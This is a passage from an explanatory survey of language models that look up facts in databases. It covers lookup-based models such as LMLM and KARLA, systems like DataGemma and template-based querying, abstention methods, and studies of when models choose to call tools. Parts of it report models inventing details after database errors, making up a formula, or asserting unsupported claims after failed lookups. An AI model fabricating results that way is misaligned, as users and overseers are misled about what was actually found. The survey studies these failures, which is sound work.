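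One measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, Co-LMLM lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 with 135 million parameters, and from 14.0 to 10.5 with 360 million. These figures leave out the loss from predicting when to make a lookup. When the team included that loss, Co-LMLM's perplexity was still lower than the baseline's.

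On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short and deliberately difficult questions, a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM trained on both Wikipedia and other web text answered 21.7% correctly, compared with 1.3% for its standard counterpart. That is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But the benchmark is meant to measure recall from memory, and Co-LMLM used a database of 240 million entries while the much larger models on the leaderboard had none. The score also gives no credit for declining to answer.

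A version of the model that wrote its queries in words, instead of using its hidden state as the query, did much worse. Trained on the same text, it got only 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified and took about 29 milliseconds to form each query, compared with 2 milliseconds using the hidden state.

This time the comparison with RAG used a standard model with the same training text:

| Correct answers (%) | Standard model with RAG | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with RAG |
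|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 42.5 | 36.9 | 48.8 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 33.9 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 15.3 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| T-REx | 86.4 | 54.5 | 86.5 |

RAG was better on T-REx, as in the earlier study, and on TriviaQA. Co-LMLM was better on the hardest questions and on the 1,399 PopQA questions about the most obscure subjects. PopQA, written by Mallen and colleagues, covers subjects of varying popularity. Combining the two methods beat either alone on every test, though only slightly on T-REx.

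Feldman and colleagues then examined 100 of Co-LMLM's PopQA answers and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model made a lookup at the right place but got the wrong fact. Asked who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books, it returned Bob Woodward, but the question meant a novel by Jonathan Kellerman. In another 12 cases, it never looked up the thing in question. Asked for the screenwriter of the 1920 film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. In the remaining case, it retrieved the right answer but failed to use it.

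Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the PopQA score from 50.6% to 53.3%. It corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. Forcing the extra lookup only where it helped would have raised the score by about 7 points instead of 2.7, so better choices about when to search could still improve results.

### Teaching an existing model to look things up

Both teams trained new models from scratch, except in the deletion test. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) added lookups to existing models through fine-tuning, a short period of further training. They used four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their main database was YAGO, which holds 109 million facts about 49 million entities. They also built a version for a biomedical database.

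KARLA has a special token for each of the 99 YAGO relations it uses, such as birthplace and author. The model can therefore name a relation in a single step and cannot produce one that does not exist. When the model wrote relations out in words instead, up to 11% of its queries on PopQA named a nonexistent relation.

For training text, GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 encyclopedia-style paragraphs from facts in the database. The team chose the facts so that each relation came up at least 1,000 times, because natural text would contain too few examples of the rare ones. One paragraph is about the Italian film director Giuseppe Tornatore. In slightly simplified form, KARLA writes a sentence from it as follows:

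| Text added | Source | Counts towards the loss in training |
|---|---|---|
| "Giuseppe Tornatore was born in" | Model | Yes |
| The token for birthplace | Model | Yes |
| "Giuseppe Tornatore", between two markers | Model | Yes |
| "Bagheria", with a short description of it | Database | No |
| ", a small town in Sicily." | Model | Yes |

Before fetching the birthplace, the software has to work out which entity in YAGO the name refers to. It finds the ten most similar entries, and a small language model picks one using the surrounding text. If the database lists several values, as it does for the awards won by Elvis Presley, the software chooses one at random.

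An LMLM repeats the returned value in its own words, but KARLA inserts the value directly into the sentence, so the model cannot miscopy it. Readers can also trace the value to an entry in the database. The rest of the sentence does not come from the database, so the model can still add a wrong detail about Sicily. In the team's test paragraphs, lookups supplied 22% of the tokens.

On the same 1,399 PopQA questions, the smallest KARLA model answered 78.6% correctly, compared with 16.4% for the Qwen3 model it started from. The largest scored 80.6%, compared with 27.3%. Making the model thirteen times larger therefore raised accuracy by 11 points without lookups but only 2 with them, as one would expect if the facts are in the database and the weights store only how to look them up. Training mattered as well as access to the database. When Crespin and colleagues gave the original 0.6-billion-parameter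 model a list of the relations and examples of how to query them, it scored 15.4%, no better than without the database.

KARLA's questions were easier than Co-LMLM's, so the two scores are not comparable. Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with the exact titles of Wikipedia articles, so the model did not have to guess which *Rage* a question was about. The software also added a short description of the subject to each prompt. Without the description, the smallest model's score fell from 78.6% to 56.0%. The team attributes the drop to the model needing information about what kind of thing the subject is before it can choose a relation.

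For comparison, a RAG system put all of YAGO's facts about the subject in the prompt. It reached 54.5% on PopQA with the smallest model. On biographies, its FActScore of 53.1 was almost the same as KARLA's 53.0, and it scored slightly higher at three of the four model sizes. But it made only 31 claims per biography, while KARLA made 41. KARLA therefore made more supported claims, about 21 compared with 17, with the same share of errors.

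When predicting the same paragraphs as plain text, without any lookups, the smallest KARLA model did worse than a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the plain version, with a perplexity of 11.2 compared with 8.8. The KARLA models almost never wrote a correct query when fine-tuned on 100 or fewer examples per relation. With 1,000 examples per relation, the smallest model named both the right subject and the right relation 87% of the time.

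### When the database contradicts the model's memory

A lookup is only useful if the model uses the result even when it differs from what the model learned in training. To test this, Crespin and colleagues made a false copy of the database. They picked 400 entities, spread evenly across four levels of Wikipedia popularity, and replaced all the facts about each with those of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for instance, received Slovakia's population, area and leader. Swapping complete sets kept the false facts consistent with one another. They then asked 1,072 questions covering 52 relations and counted an answer as correct if it matched the false database.

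KARLA, in its 4-billion-parameter version, gave the database's answer 96.1% of the time without further training. The same Qwen3 model without KARLA's training, given the false facts in its prompt, did so 87.3% of the time. The gap was widest for the best-known entities:

| Answers that match the false database (%) | Least-known quarter | Second | Third | Best-known quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
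| KARLA | 97.3 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Facts in the prompt | 89.1 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 77.8 |

The team also tried training the false facts into the weights, which took hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy.

When the model with facts in its prompt made an error, it sometimes gave the real-world answer instead of the one in the prompt. For example, it gave "Bulgarians" as the demonym of Bulgaria, although the prompt gave a transliterated Arabic word for Slovaks. Its answer could also match neither the prompt nor the real world. The prompt gave Bulgaria's date of creation as 1 January 1993, but the model gave 1 January 1946, which is also false.

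KARLA scores high largely because, once it has written the right query, the software puts the database's value into the sentence and the model cannot reject it. Its remaining errors were mostly wrong relations and wrongly identified entities. The test therefore measures how well KARLA writes queries more than how well it judges evidence. The other model had to find the relevant fact in a list and could still ignore it. That model also had not been trained to follow instructions, and Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that its score depends on how they worded the prompt.

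Much larger models show a similar pattern under some conditions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a confident false statement before each of 450 PopQA questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. An assistant that drafts an answer and then searches to check it may be in much the same position. All five models in the study were more likely to keep their own answer when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick switched answers on 84.6% of questions about the least-known third of subjects and 53.8% of those about the best-known third.

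Instructions about which source to use also affect models' answers, though models do not follow them reliably. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a passage that either agreed with their memory or contradicted it. Some contradictions were plausible and others absurd, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory, the largest gap of any model in the study. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it got 89.2% right if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage was absurd and only 33.7% if it was wrong but plausible.

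GPT-5.2 sometimes overrode a passage when it should have followed it, and it often followed passages it should have ignored. Sun and colleagues may have seen much more resistance than Jeripity Venkata because some of their passages were absurd, whereas the false answers in Jeripity Venkata's study were at least of the right kind. Outside a test, resisting an absurd passage is usually correct. The swapped-facts test gives credit only for following the swapped facts, and KARLA would copy a mistaken or vandalised entry into its text just as it would a true one.

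*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a retrieved passage is less likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes often than when it never changes. If so, the facts most in need of a lookup would be the hardest to correct with one, which is a problem for systems meant to stay up to date. Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect, using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry to estimate change, and found none. But the test used PopQA, which asks mostly who wrote or directed existing works and what genre they belong to, and these facts hardly ever change.

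### When the database lacks the fact

All three teams also ran their models with the database disabled. The results give some idea of how much the weights still hold:

| Score (%) | Model without lookups | With the database | Database disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382 million parameters: biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, 382 million: T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million: TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
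| Co-LMLM, 360 million: SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| KARLA, 0.6 billion: PopQA | 16.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| KARLA, 8 billion: PopQA | 27.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 |

Without their databases, the LMLM and Co-LMLM did worse on these tests than ordinary models trained on the same text. Masking the answers during pretraining had evidently kept many facts out of the weights, but not all of them, since the LMLM still scored 38.5% on T-REx. KARLA without its database did about as well as the original Qwen3 model. Qwen3 had learned its facts before the fine-tuning began, and masking new text does not erase them. KARLA therefore has more facts in its weights to use when a lookup fails, though they may be out of date.

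In normal use, a database will lack some facts. An LMLM's software measures how similar the query is to the closest entry, with 1 as the maximum, and returns the word "unknown" instead of a value if the similarity is below 0.6. The training text contained no such cases, so the model has not learned what to write next, and Zhao and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Co-LMLM uses a threshold of 0.7. If no entry is similar enough, the model continues without a lookup and answers from whatever is in its weights.

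Crespin and colleagues trained KARLA to handle failed lookups. They replaced the results of a random 10% of the lookups in its training text with a special failure token, to teach the model to carry on from memory, and it learned to do so. When the database was disabled and every lookup failed, the smallest KARLA model still made 40 claims per biography, as many as when the database worked, but the share of claims with support fell from 53.0% to 23.2%. The larger models also made about as many claims as before, with far less support. Although each failure token clearly marked a failed lookup, the models did not become more cautious.

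KARLA looks facts up but has not learned to say "I don't know" when a lookup fails. If a wrong answer loses 1 point (L = 1) and every response on PopQA that was not correct was wrong, the smallest model with its database disabled would average 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 points per question. It would do better to say "I don't know" after every failed lookup. The 8-billion-parameter model would average −0.46, so a larger memory does not solve the problem on questions this obscure.

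The failure token could still be useful to a developer. The software records which lookups succeeded, so it can identify which parts of a text came from the database and could flag or withhold the rest. Some systems go further and block the model from supplying its own value. In KARLA, however, a failed lookup may mean that the database lacks the fact, that the model chose the wrong relation, or that the software chose the wrong entity. Searching the same database again would be pointless only in the first case.

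Some questions will always fall outside the database. KARLA can look up new entities when it is given a new version of YAGO, but each new relation needs its own token and more training. It does not yet handle questions that require several lookups in a row, such as where the director of a certain film was born. LMLMs can phrase a relation in any words, and their database contains 8.5 million different relations, so the software has to match queries to entries by similarity, which sometimes returns the wrong fact. Entity matching is probably a bigger problem in practice than the KARLA results suggest. Replacing KARLA's two-stage matching with a simpler method changed PopQA accuracy by only about a point, but the questions already contained exact Wikipedia titles, which users asking about *Rage* or a town called Boston will not usually give.

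The models were also small. The LMLMs and Co-LMLMs trained from scratch had fewer than 400 million parameters, the existing model that Zhao and colleagues adapted for their deletion test had about 1 billion, and the largest KARLA model had 8 billion. All except the deletion-test model completed encyclopedia-style text and had no training as conversational assistants. Larger models memorize more, and the swapped-facts results suggest that they might depart from a database's answers more often on famous subjects if they had to restate those answers themselves. Nobody has yet tested whether masking the answers during pretraining would prevent this in a model of commercial size.

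## Systems built so that the database supplies the value

KARLA's software inserts the database's value into the sentence, but when a lookup fails, the model fills the gap from memory. Other developers have tried to design the whole system to make the model defer to the database, so that less depends on what the model has learned. Most of the evidence for their designs comes from demonstrations and small tests.

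### A database figure beside the model's own

Google released an early system of this kind, DataGemma, in September 2024. It draws on Data Commons, a Google project that collects public statistics from the United Nations, census offices, health agencies and similar bodies. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of DataGemma.

In retrieval-interleaved generation (RIG), the model writes a number as usual and puts a short plain-English query beside it, such as "How many auto thefts in Palo Alto". The model learned to do this from about 400 sample answers. Software picks out the statistic and the place from the query, fits them to one of a small set of query templates and fetches the figure. The user then sees both numbers.

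The team put 101 questions to two RIG models, with 7 and 27 billion parameters, and had evaluators check each figure that Data Commons returned:

| | 7 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Figures returned | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own number right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Data Commons was right far more often than the model, but about two in five of its figures were not right. In a few cases (2.7% and 7.0%), only the model's number was right, and a reader who sees two different numbers cannot easily identify these cases.

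Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that only 23–24% of queries got a response, although their tables imply 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Queries failed most often because Data Commons did not have the data. The model writes its own number before the lookup, so when the lookup fails, the reader has only that number, which is less reliable than a figure from Data Commons would be, and nothing to check it against.

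The retrieval-augmented version works in the opposite order. A small model turns the user's question into simpler queries, software fetches whole tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then answers with the tables in its prompt. About 99% of the numbers it cited matched the retrieved tables, though a number copied correctly from the wrong table would also count as accurate. Of the conclusions it drew from the tables, 72–76% were accurate. But it used Data Commons figures in its answers to only 24–29% of the 101 questions. Without the tables, Gemini gave statistics for 9% of the questions and got 39% of them right.

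Google has since released software that lets other AI agents use Data Commons. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced the software but gave no accuracy figures. Google now also runs it on its own servers, according to *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026).

### Keeping the model away from the value

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes a stricter rule: a component that can make things up may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. The paper describes a system for querying sales data that Wu led at Apple and that ran for about two years. It handled a request in five steps:

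1. A language model and other software work out what the user wants and ask for missing details. A user might type "sales" and then "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton".
2. A fixed program matches these details to one of a few thousand question templates, written in advance by people who know the database.
3. The system restates the question ("What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?") and the user confirms it.
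4. Another fixed program turns the confirmed question into a database query, always in the same way, and the database computes the value.
5. The system puts the result into a sentence.

If no template fits, the system declines and suggests the nearest questions it can answer. It can also detect when a reasonable-sounding request has no single right answer. In Wu's example, some stores are both "premium-tier" and "standard authorized", so adding the two groups' sales counts those stores twice. The system asked the user to choose one group. A model writing its own query would probably have returned a plausible total, and the user could not have told whether it was inflated.

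A language model that writes the final sentence could still miscopy the number. Wu's system avoided this by inserting the number into a fixed sentence. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, suggests a check for systems that let the model write freely. The model tags each number with the identifier of a database entry, and the display software marks the number as verified only if it matches that entry. In one example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the software flags the model's 5.69% because the rule in this example requires an exact match. Solatorio proves that a number without a matching entry is never marked as verified, but the software does not check whether the entry answers the user's question. The paper includes a sample implementation but no measurements.

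Wu also leaves out figures for accuracy, speed and use because they are confidential. The team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for details or declined. The main argument for the design is that users notice a refusal but not a fluent wrong answer. Wu acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly. A test would have to count how many errors users catch with each kind of system. By the end of Wu's time on the project, the company was moving to an agent that writes its own queries. The agent covers more questions but can again return a fluent wrong answer.

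The best measurements come from a similar design without the confirmation step. In the system that Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, built, the model chooses from a list of permitted concepts and of routes between them. One route links an insurance policy to the person who holds it, for instance, and another links it to the agent who sold it. Code then writes the query. Ai compared this with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writing queries directly. Each system answered 38 questions about an insurance database three times:

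| Outcome (of 114 runs) | Model writes the query | Code writes the query |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 113 |
| Wrong | 29 | 0 |
| Right on this data, but the query looked faulty | 7 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 1 |

Coverage was almost the same, so answering less often cannot explain the improvement. But Ai developed the system while looking at these questions and gave it a hand-written map of the business that the other system did not have. Ai also dropped six questions after seeing the results, mostly because the reference answer was faulty or did not run on the test database. With those six included, the system was right on all three runs for 38 of 44 questions, compared with 22 for direct query writing. Nearly every question was answerable, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system declines when it should.

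Direct query writing also does poorly in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), where GPT-5.5, the best of three leading agents, was right 57% of the time on a single try.

### Abstention with and without a confidence estimate

Wu calls this way of declining structural abstention. The system cannot express an unsupported request as a query, so it never runs one or produces an answer that has to be judged. In statistical abstention, a system produces a candidate answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and withholds it if the estimate is too low. Most research on abstention, including the training experiments discussed later, is about the statistical kind.

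Structural abstention needs no estimate of p, the chance that the model's own answer is right. It does not make the model better at recognising what it knows, because a list written by people determines which questions the system answers. The system will decline some questions that the model could have answered correctly. Wu suggests combining the two approaches by having a model attempt the requests that fit no template, then applying a confidence check to its answers.

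Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with an outside check, or gate. The paper calls the gate structural, but in Wu's terms it is statistical, since it compares a score with a threshold:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P is the overlap in wording between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the text supplied with the question. The gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55.

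Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. Ten had a clear answer in the supplied text. For the other forty the right response was to abstain: the text lacked the answer, gave two contradictory answers or was merely on the same topic, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to a question that had none. Three older OpenAI models each answered under four conditions:

| Correct answers and correct abstentions (%) | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
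|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 94 | 76 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 98 | 80 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 98 | 82 | 98 |

A program that always declined would score 80% on this test, about as much as the gate alone. Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for two of the models and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by one question. The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where it let through seven wrong responses out of ten from each GPT-4o model. The model had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the score looked good. The instruction made both models decline all ten of these questions, but it also made them decline one of the ten answerable questions.

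The gate seemed more useful in a second test, but that test shows only that the gate is strict when there is no source, not that it can separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given 100 questions with no supplied text and told to abstain. It did so on 62, and the gate raised this to 100. C is always 0 without a text, so an answer gets through only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. Hintsanen also counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The combined method takes about 22 model calls per question.

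### When the database fails

A model that writes the reply itself can invent a result when the database returns none. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested this with opening requests from MultiWOZ and SGD, two collections of dialogues in which users ask for help with things like hotels, restaurants and flights. Six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters replied after receiving a simulated database response, which was a valid result, an error such as a timeout, an empty result or a result of the wrong kind. A plain prompt only passed on the response, while a guided prompt included instructions for each case and a ban on making up names or bookings.

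| Replies with invented details (%) | MultiWOZ, plain | MultiWOZ, guided | SGD, plain | SGD, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | 39.7 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | 34.3 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Wrong kind of result | 47.8 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 17.0 |

On MultiWOZ, the guided prompt cut the rate of invention across the three kinds of failure from 41% to 20%. The paper's averages, 30.5% and 15.3%, are lower because they include valid results, on which no model invented anything. The prompt helped most with outright errors and least with empty results. Its effect also varied by model. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 37.8% to 5.8% by the paper's averages, but Phi-3 did worse with the guided prompt than with a simple instruction to be honest about failures.

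These percentages may be too high because a program counted the inventions by matching word patterns. Nine people rated 60 of the replies and found no false claims in those that followed an empty result. They found some after errors and after results of the wrong kind, but none in replies to the guided prompt.

During a database outage, a system that follows Wu's rule has no value to report, whatever the model would have guessed. Solatorio's software would still display an invented number, but without the mark. A RIG system would show only the model's own number, as it does when Data Commons lacks the data.

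### A right value for the wrong question

In the International Monetary Fund's StatGPT tool, a model writes a query and official databases supply the figure. The IMF (2025) promised "no hallucinations" for this reason in slides about the tool. The IMF's *StatGPT* (2026) reports that ordinary chatbots often gave figures that looked reasonable but were wrong. A wrong query could still return a real figure for the wrong country, year or definition, which would look just as reasonable and come with an official source.

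DataGemma's results show how common this can be. For 21–27% of the figures that Data Commons returned, the evaluators traced the error to its query software, which had given a related statistic, often because the right one was not available. Another 7% were wrong because the model's query did not capture what the sentence was about. These systems never answer from memory, so the term that matters in the lookup rule is q, the chance that a lookup leads to a right answer. With q at 0.58 and no penalty for lookups, a system that reports every figure gains 0.16 points on average if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but loses 0.68 if the penalty is 3, in which case it should decline to answer.

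Rules in code can prevent some misreadings but not all. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) had models write queries and used code to check them against a company's rules, such as which records a user may see. On 40 deliberately difficult questions about vehicle safety complaints, none of four models broke the access rules or left out a required filter in any of three runs. However, the models had to recognise for themselves when a measure had no approved definition, and Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs. When the right response was to decline or ask for clarification, the models did so 71–86% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B got only 25% of its results right, even though it broke no access or filter rules.

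The system in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) relies less on the model's judgment. It treats "revenue" as ambiguous because the company's list of definitions contains two kinds of revenue, whether or not a model flags the word. This rule can catch only ambiguities that are in the list. Ai's system has a similar gap, since the model can choose a permitted route that the user did not mean. Wu's confirmation step is meant to catch these errors, but users may agree without reading carefully, and they cannot see a mistake in the template itself.

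The other drawback is limited coverage. Ai cites a 2026 study on the same insurance data by dbt, which makes software of this kind. A system limited to approved definitions got 72.7% of the questions right, compared with 64.5% for a model writing queries directly. The system with approved definitions answered only the questions they covered. Extending them takes work by someone who knows the data, so Wu recommends the design only where the same kinds of question keep coming up, users cannot check the query and errors do more harm than refusals. An analyst who asks new kinds of question each time and can read the queries would be better off with a model that writes them freely.

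## Experiments on when models choose to search

A system built on approved templates fixes in advance which answers come from the database. Most assistants instead give the model a search tool and let it decide whether to use it for each question. The model can over-search, looking up a fact that it could have given correctly from memory, or under-search, answering from memory when its memory is not good enough.

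Researchers detect both by taking the tool away and repeating the question. If the model answers correctly without the tool, it did not need to search; otherwise it did. A single correct answer can be luck, so some teams ask several times to estimate p, the chance that the model answers correctly from memory. They still have to choose the value of p above which a search counts as needless. In the first example of the lookup rule, searching was the better choice until p reached 0.85, so a study that sets this cutoff at 0.5 will label some sensible searches as over-search.

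### Needless calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, turned over-use into a rate. Let α be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and β the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. Then

overuse rate = α × β

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the overuse rate was 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for Mistral 7B. The rate is a share of all questions, so it must be low for a model that can solve few of them without tools. Llama solved 82% of GSM8K without tools and Mistral solved 51%, so β is roughly 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. The two models therefore differ less in their habits than in their overuse rates. The rate also doesn't measure under-use, because it excludes every question that the model gets wrong without tools.

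Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, repeated the measurement on newer models. Each model answered every GSM8K question eight times without tools, and the team called a question simple for that model if at least half of the answers were right. Then it offered the tools:

| Group of models | Calls per simple question | Calls per hard question | Simple questions right without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
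|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2 | 86.4 |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2 | 89.9 |
| Six other open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8 | 81.3 |

The gaps between the first two columns of figures are small, whereas a model that called tools only when it needed them would show a large gap. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved unaided, and often made no call on problems it almost never solved.

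Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the clutter that tool results add to the model's input, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple questions while making only 0.10 calls per question, so clutter would have had to cause wrong answers to more than two in five of the questions with a call. Some questions also counted as simple because the model got them right by luck the first time, and it would have scored lower on those in a second round even without tools.

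The second group in the table learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem several times, software checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These models made 65% more calls on simple questions than the other open models, but the comparison mixes different starting models, and the individual figures range from 0.21 to 3.09 calls. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence because they tracked tool use during training, and found that the number of rounds with a tool call rose by 65%. A reward based only on the final answer gives the same credit for one call as for five, so it does not discourage extra calls. When the team also rewarded efficiency, tool use fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. All of these results concern maths,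 where a tool call does a calculation. Skipping a search involves a different risk, because a search can return the wrong fact.

### Need, utility and cost

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to search into three parts, because a model may need help and still gain nothing from a search. Need is whether the model falls short of an acceptable score by itself. Utility is its score with the tool minus its score without it. Affordability is whether the gain is worth the cost or, when the number of searches is fixed, whether the model uses them where they gain most. In terms of the lookup rule, need depends on p, utility also depends on q, and affordability adds the cost c.

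The team had seven models describe 500 people, places and other things that came up in real chat logs. Each model worked without search, then with compulsory search, then with a free choice, and another language model checked the claims. The results for four of them were:

| Factual score (share of questions searched) | No search | Always search | Free choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
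| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was choosing case by case. GPT-5.5 searched about a third of the time and scored no better than it did without search. No real system can reach the scores in the last column, because they use the better of two graded answers for each item, so chance differences between the answers raise them.

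Unnecessary searches reduced accuracy and cost money. Requiring GPT-OSS-120B to search improved its answers on 44% of the 350 items where it had done poorly or moderately without search, but worsened them on 32% of the 150 items where it had done well.

Wu and colleagues then trained small networks to predict need and utility from the model's hidden state after it had read a question. The networks generally predicted need more accurately than the model did when asked whether it needed help. Their predictions of utility were unreliable, as one might expect, since the hidden state is computed before the search and cannot contain its results.

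When Gemma 3 27B had only enough searches for 40% of the questions, giving those searches to the questions with the highest predicted need raised its score from 0.67 to 0.71. The 0.67 comes from a weak baseline in which the model chose when to search until the searches ran out, so the order of the questions partly determined which ones got a search.

### Reading need from the model's hidden state

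Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, asked whether models make poor choices about when to use tools because they lack the information to decide or because they fail to act on it. They built a test, When2Tool, with 15 kinds of single-step task and three kinds that chain three steps. Some tasks require calculation, some require facts, and some require following a long procedure without error, such as tracing a computer program. Each kind has three levels of difficulty. An easy factual task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one concerns an invented place or event, so no model can have learned the answer. Without tools, the six models tested, which have 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, solved 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

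When tools were available, the models called them freely. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly did reduce calls, including ones that mattered. On hard tasks, this instruction removed an average of 0.35 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points. Accuracy therefore fell by about 31 points for each call removed per task, compared with 11 points on easy tasks.

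The team also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This removed some needless calls but still lowered accuracy a lot on hard tasks. Both Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then almost never produced a valid call, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. These models failed to follow the format, so their results are weak evidence of how well they judge when they need a tool.

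The information was nevertheless present in the hidden states. Sun and colleagues read it with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as its input:

1. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task 1 if the model failed and 0 if it succeeded.
2. They ran the model over each prompt and recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer, before the model had written anything.
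3. They fitted a formula that turns these numbers into a probability that the model needs the tool:

n = σ(w·x + b)

x is the combined list of hidden-state numbers, w holds one fitted weight for each, b is a constant, and σ is again the S-shaped function. Fitting takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

The team tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks. When a task the model fails unaided is paired at random with one it solves, the failed task has the higher n in 89–96% of cases, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%. Among medium tasks alone, where the model's success is hardest to predict, the figure was 83–91%.

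These scores do not prove that a model has privileged access to its own memory. Any reader could guess that multiplying numbers in the trillions needs a calculator, and a classifier could learn the same from the wording. Comparing tasks within one level of difficulty partly addresses this, but each level still mixes easier and harder kinds of task.

To use the probe, Sun and colleagues compare n with a threshold and write the opening of the model's reply accordingly. Below the threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Above it, the reply begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and may still do otherwise. Raising the threshold saves more calls, so a developer can adjust the balance gradually. With a threshold of 0.5, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average across the six models. The averages conceal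 large differences, as the changes for the five larger models show:

| Change from the default prompt | "Use sparingly": calls | Accuracy (points) | Probe: calls | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −77% | −18.5 | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −54% | −16.3 | −45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20% | −0.8 | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −23% | +2.0 | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −22% | +1.1 | −34% | +5.2 |

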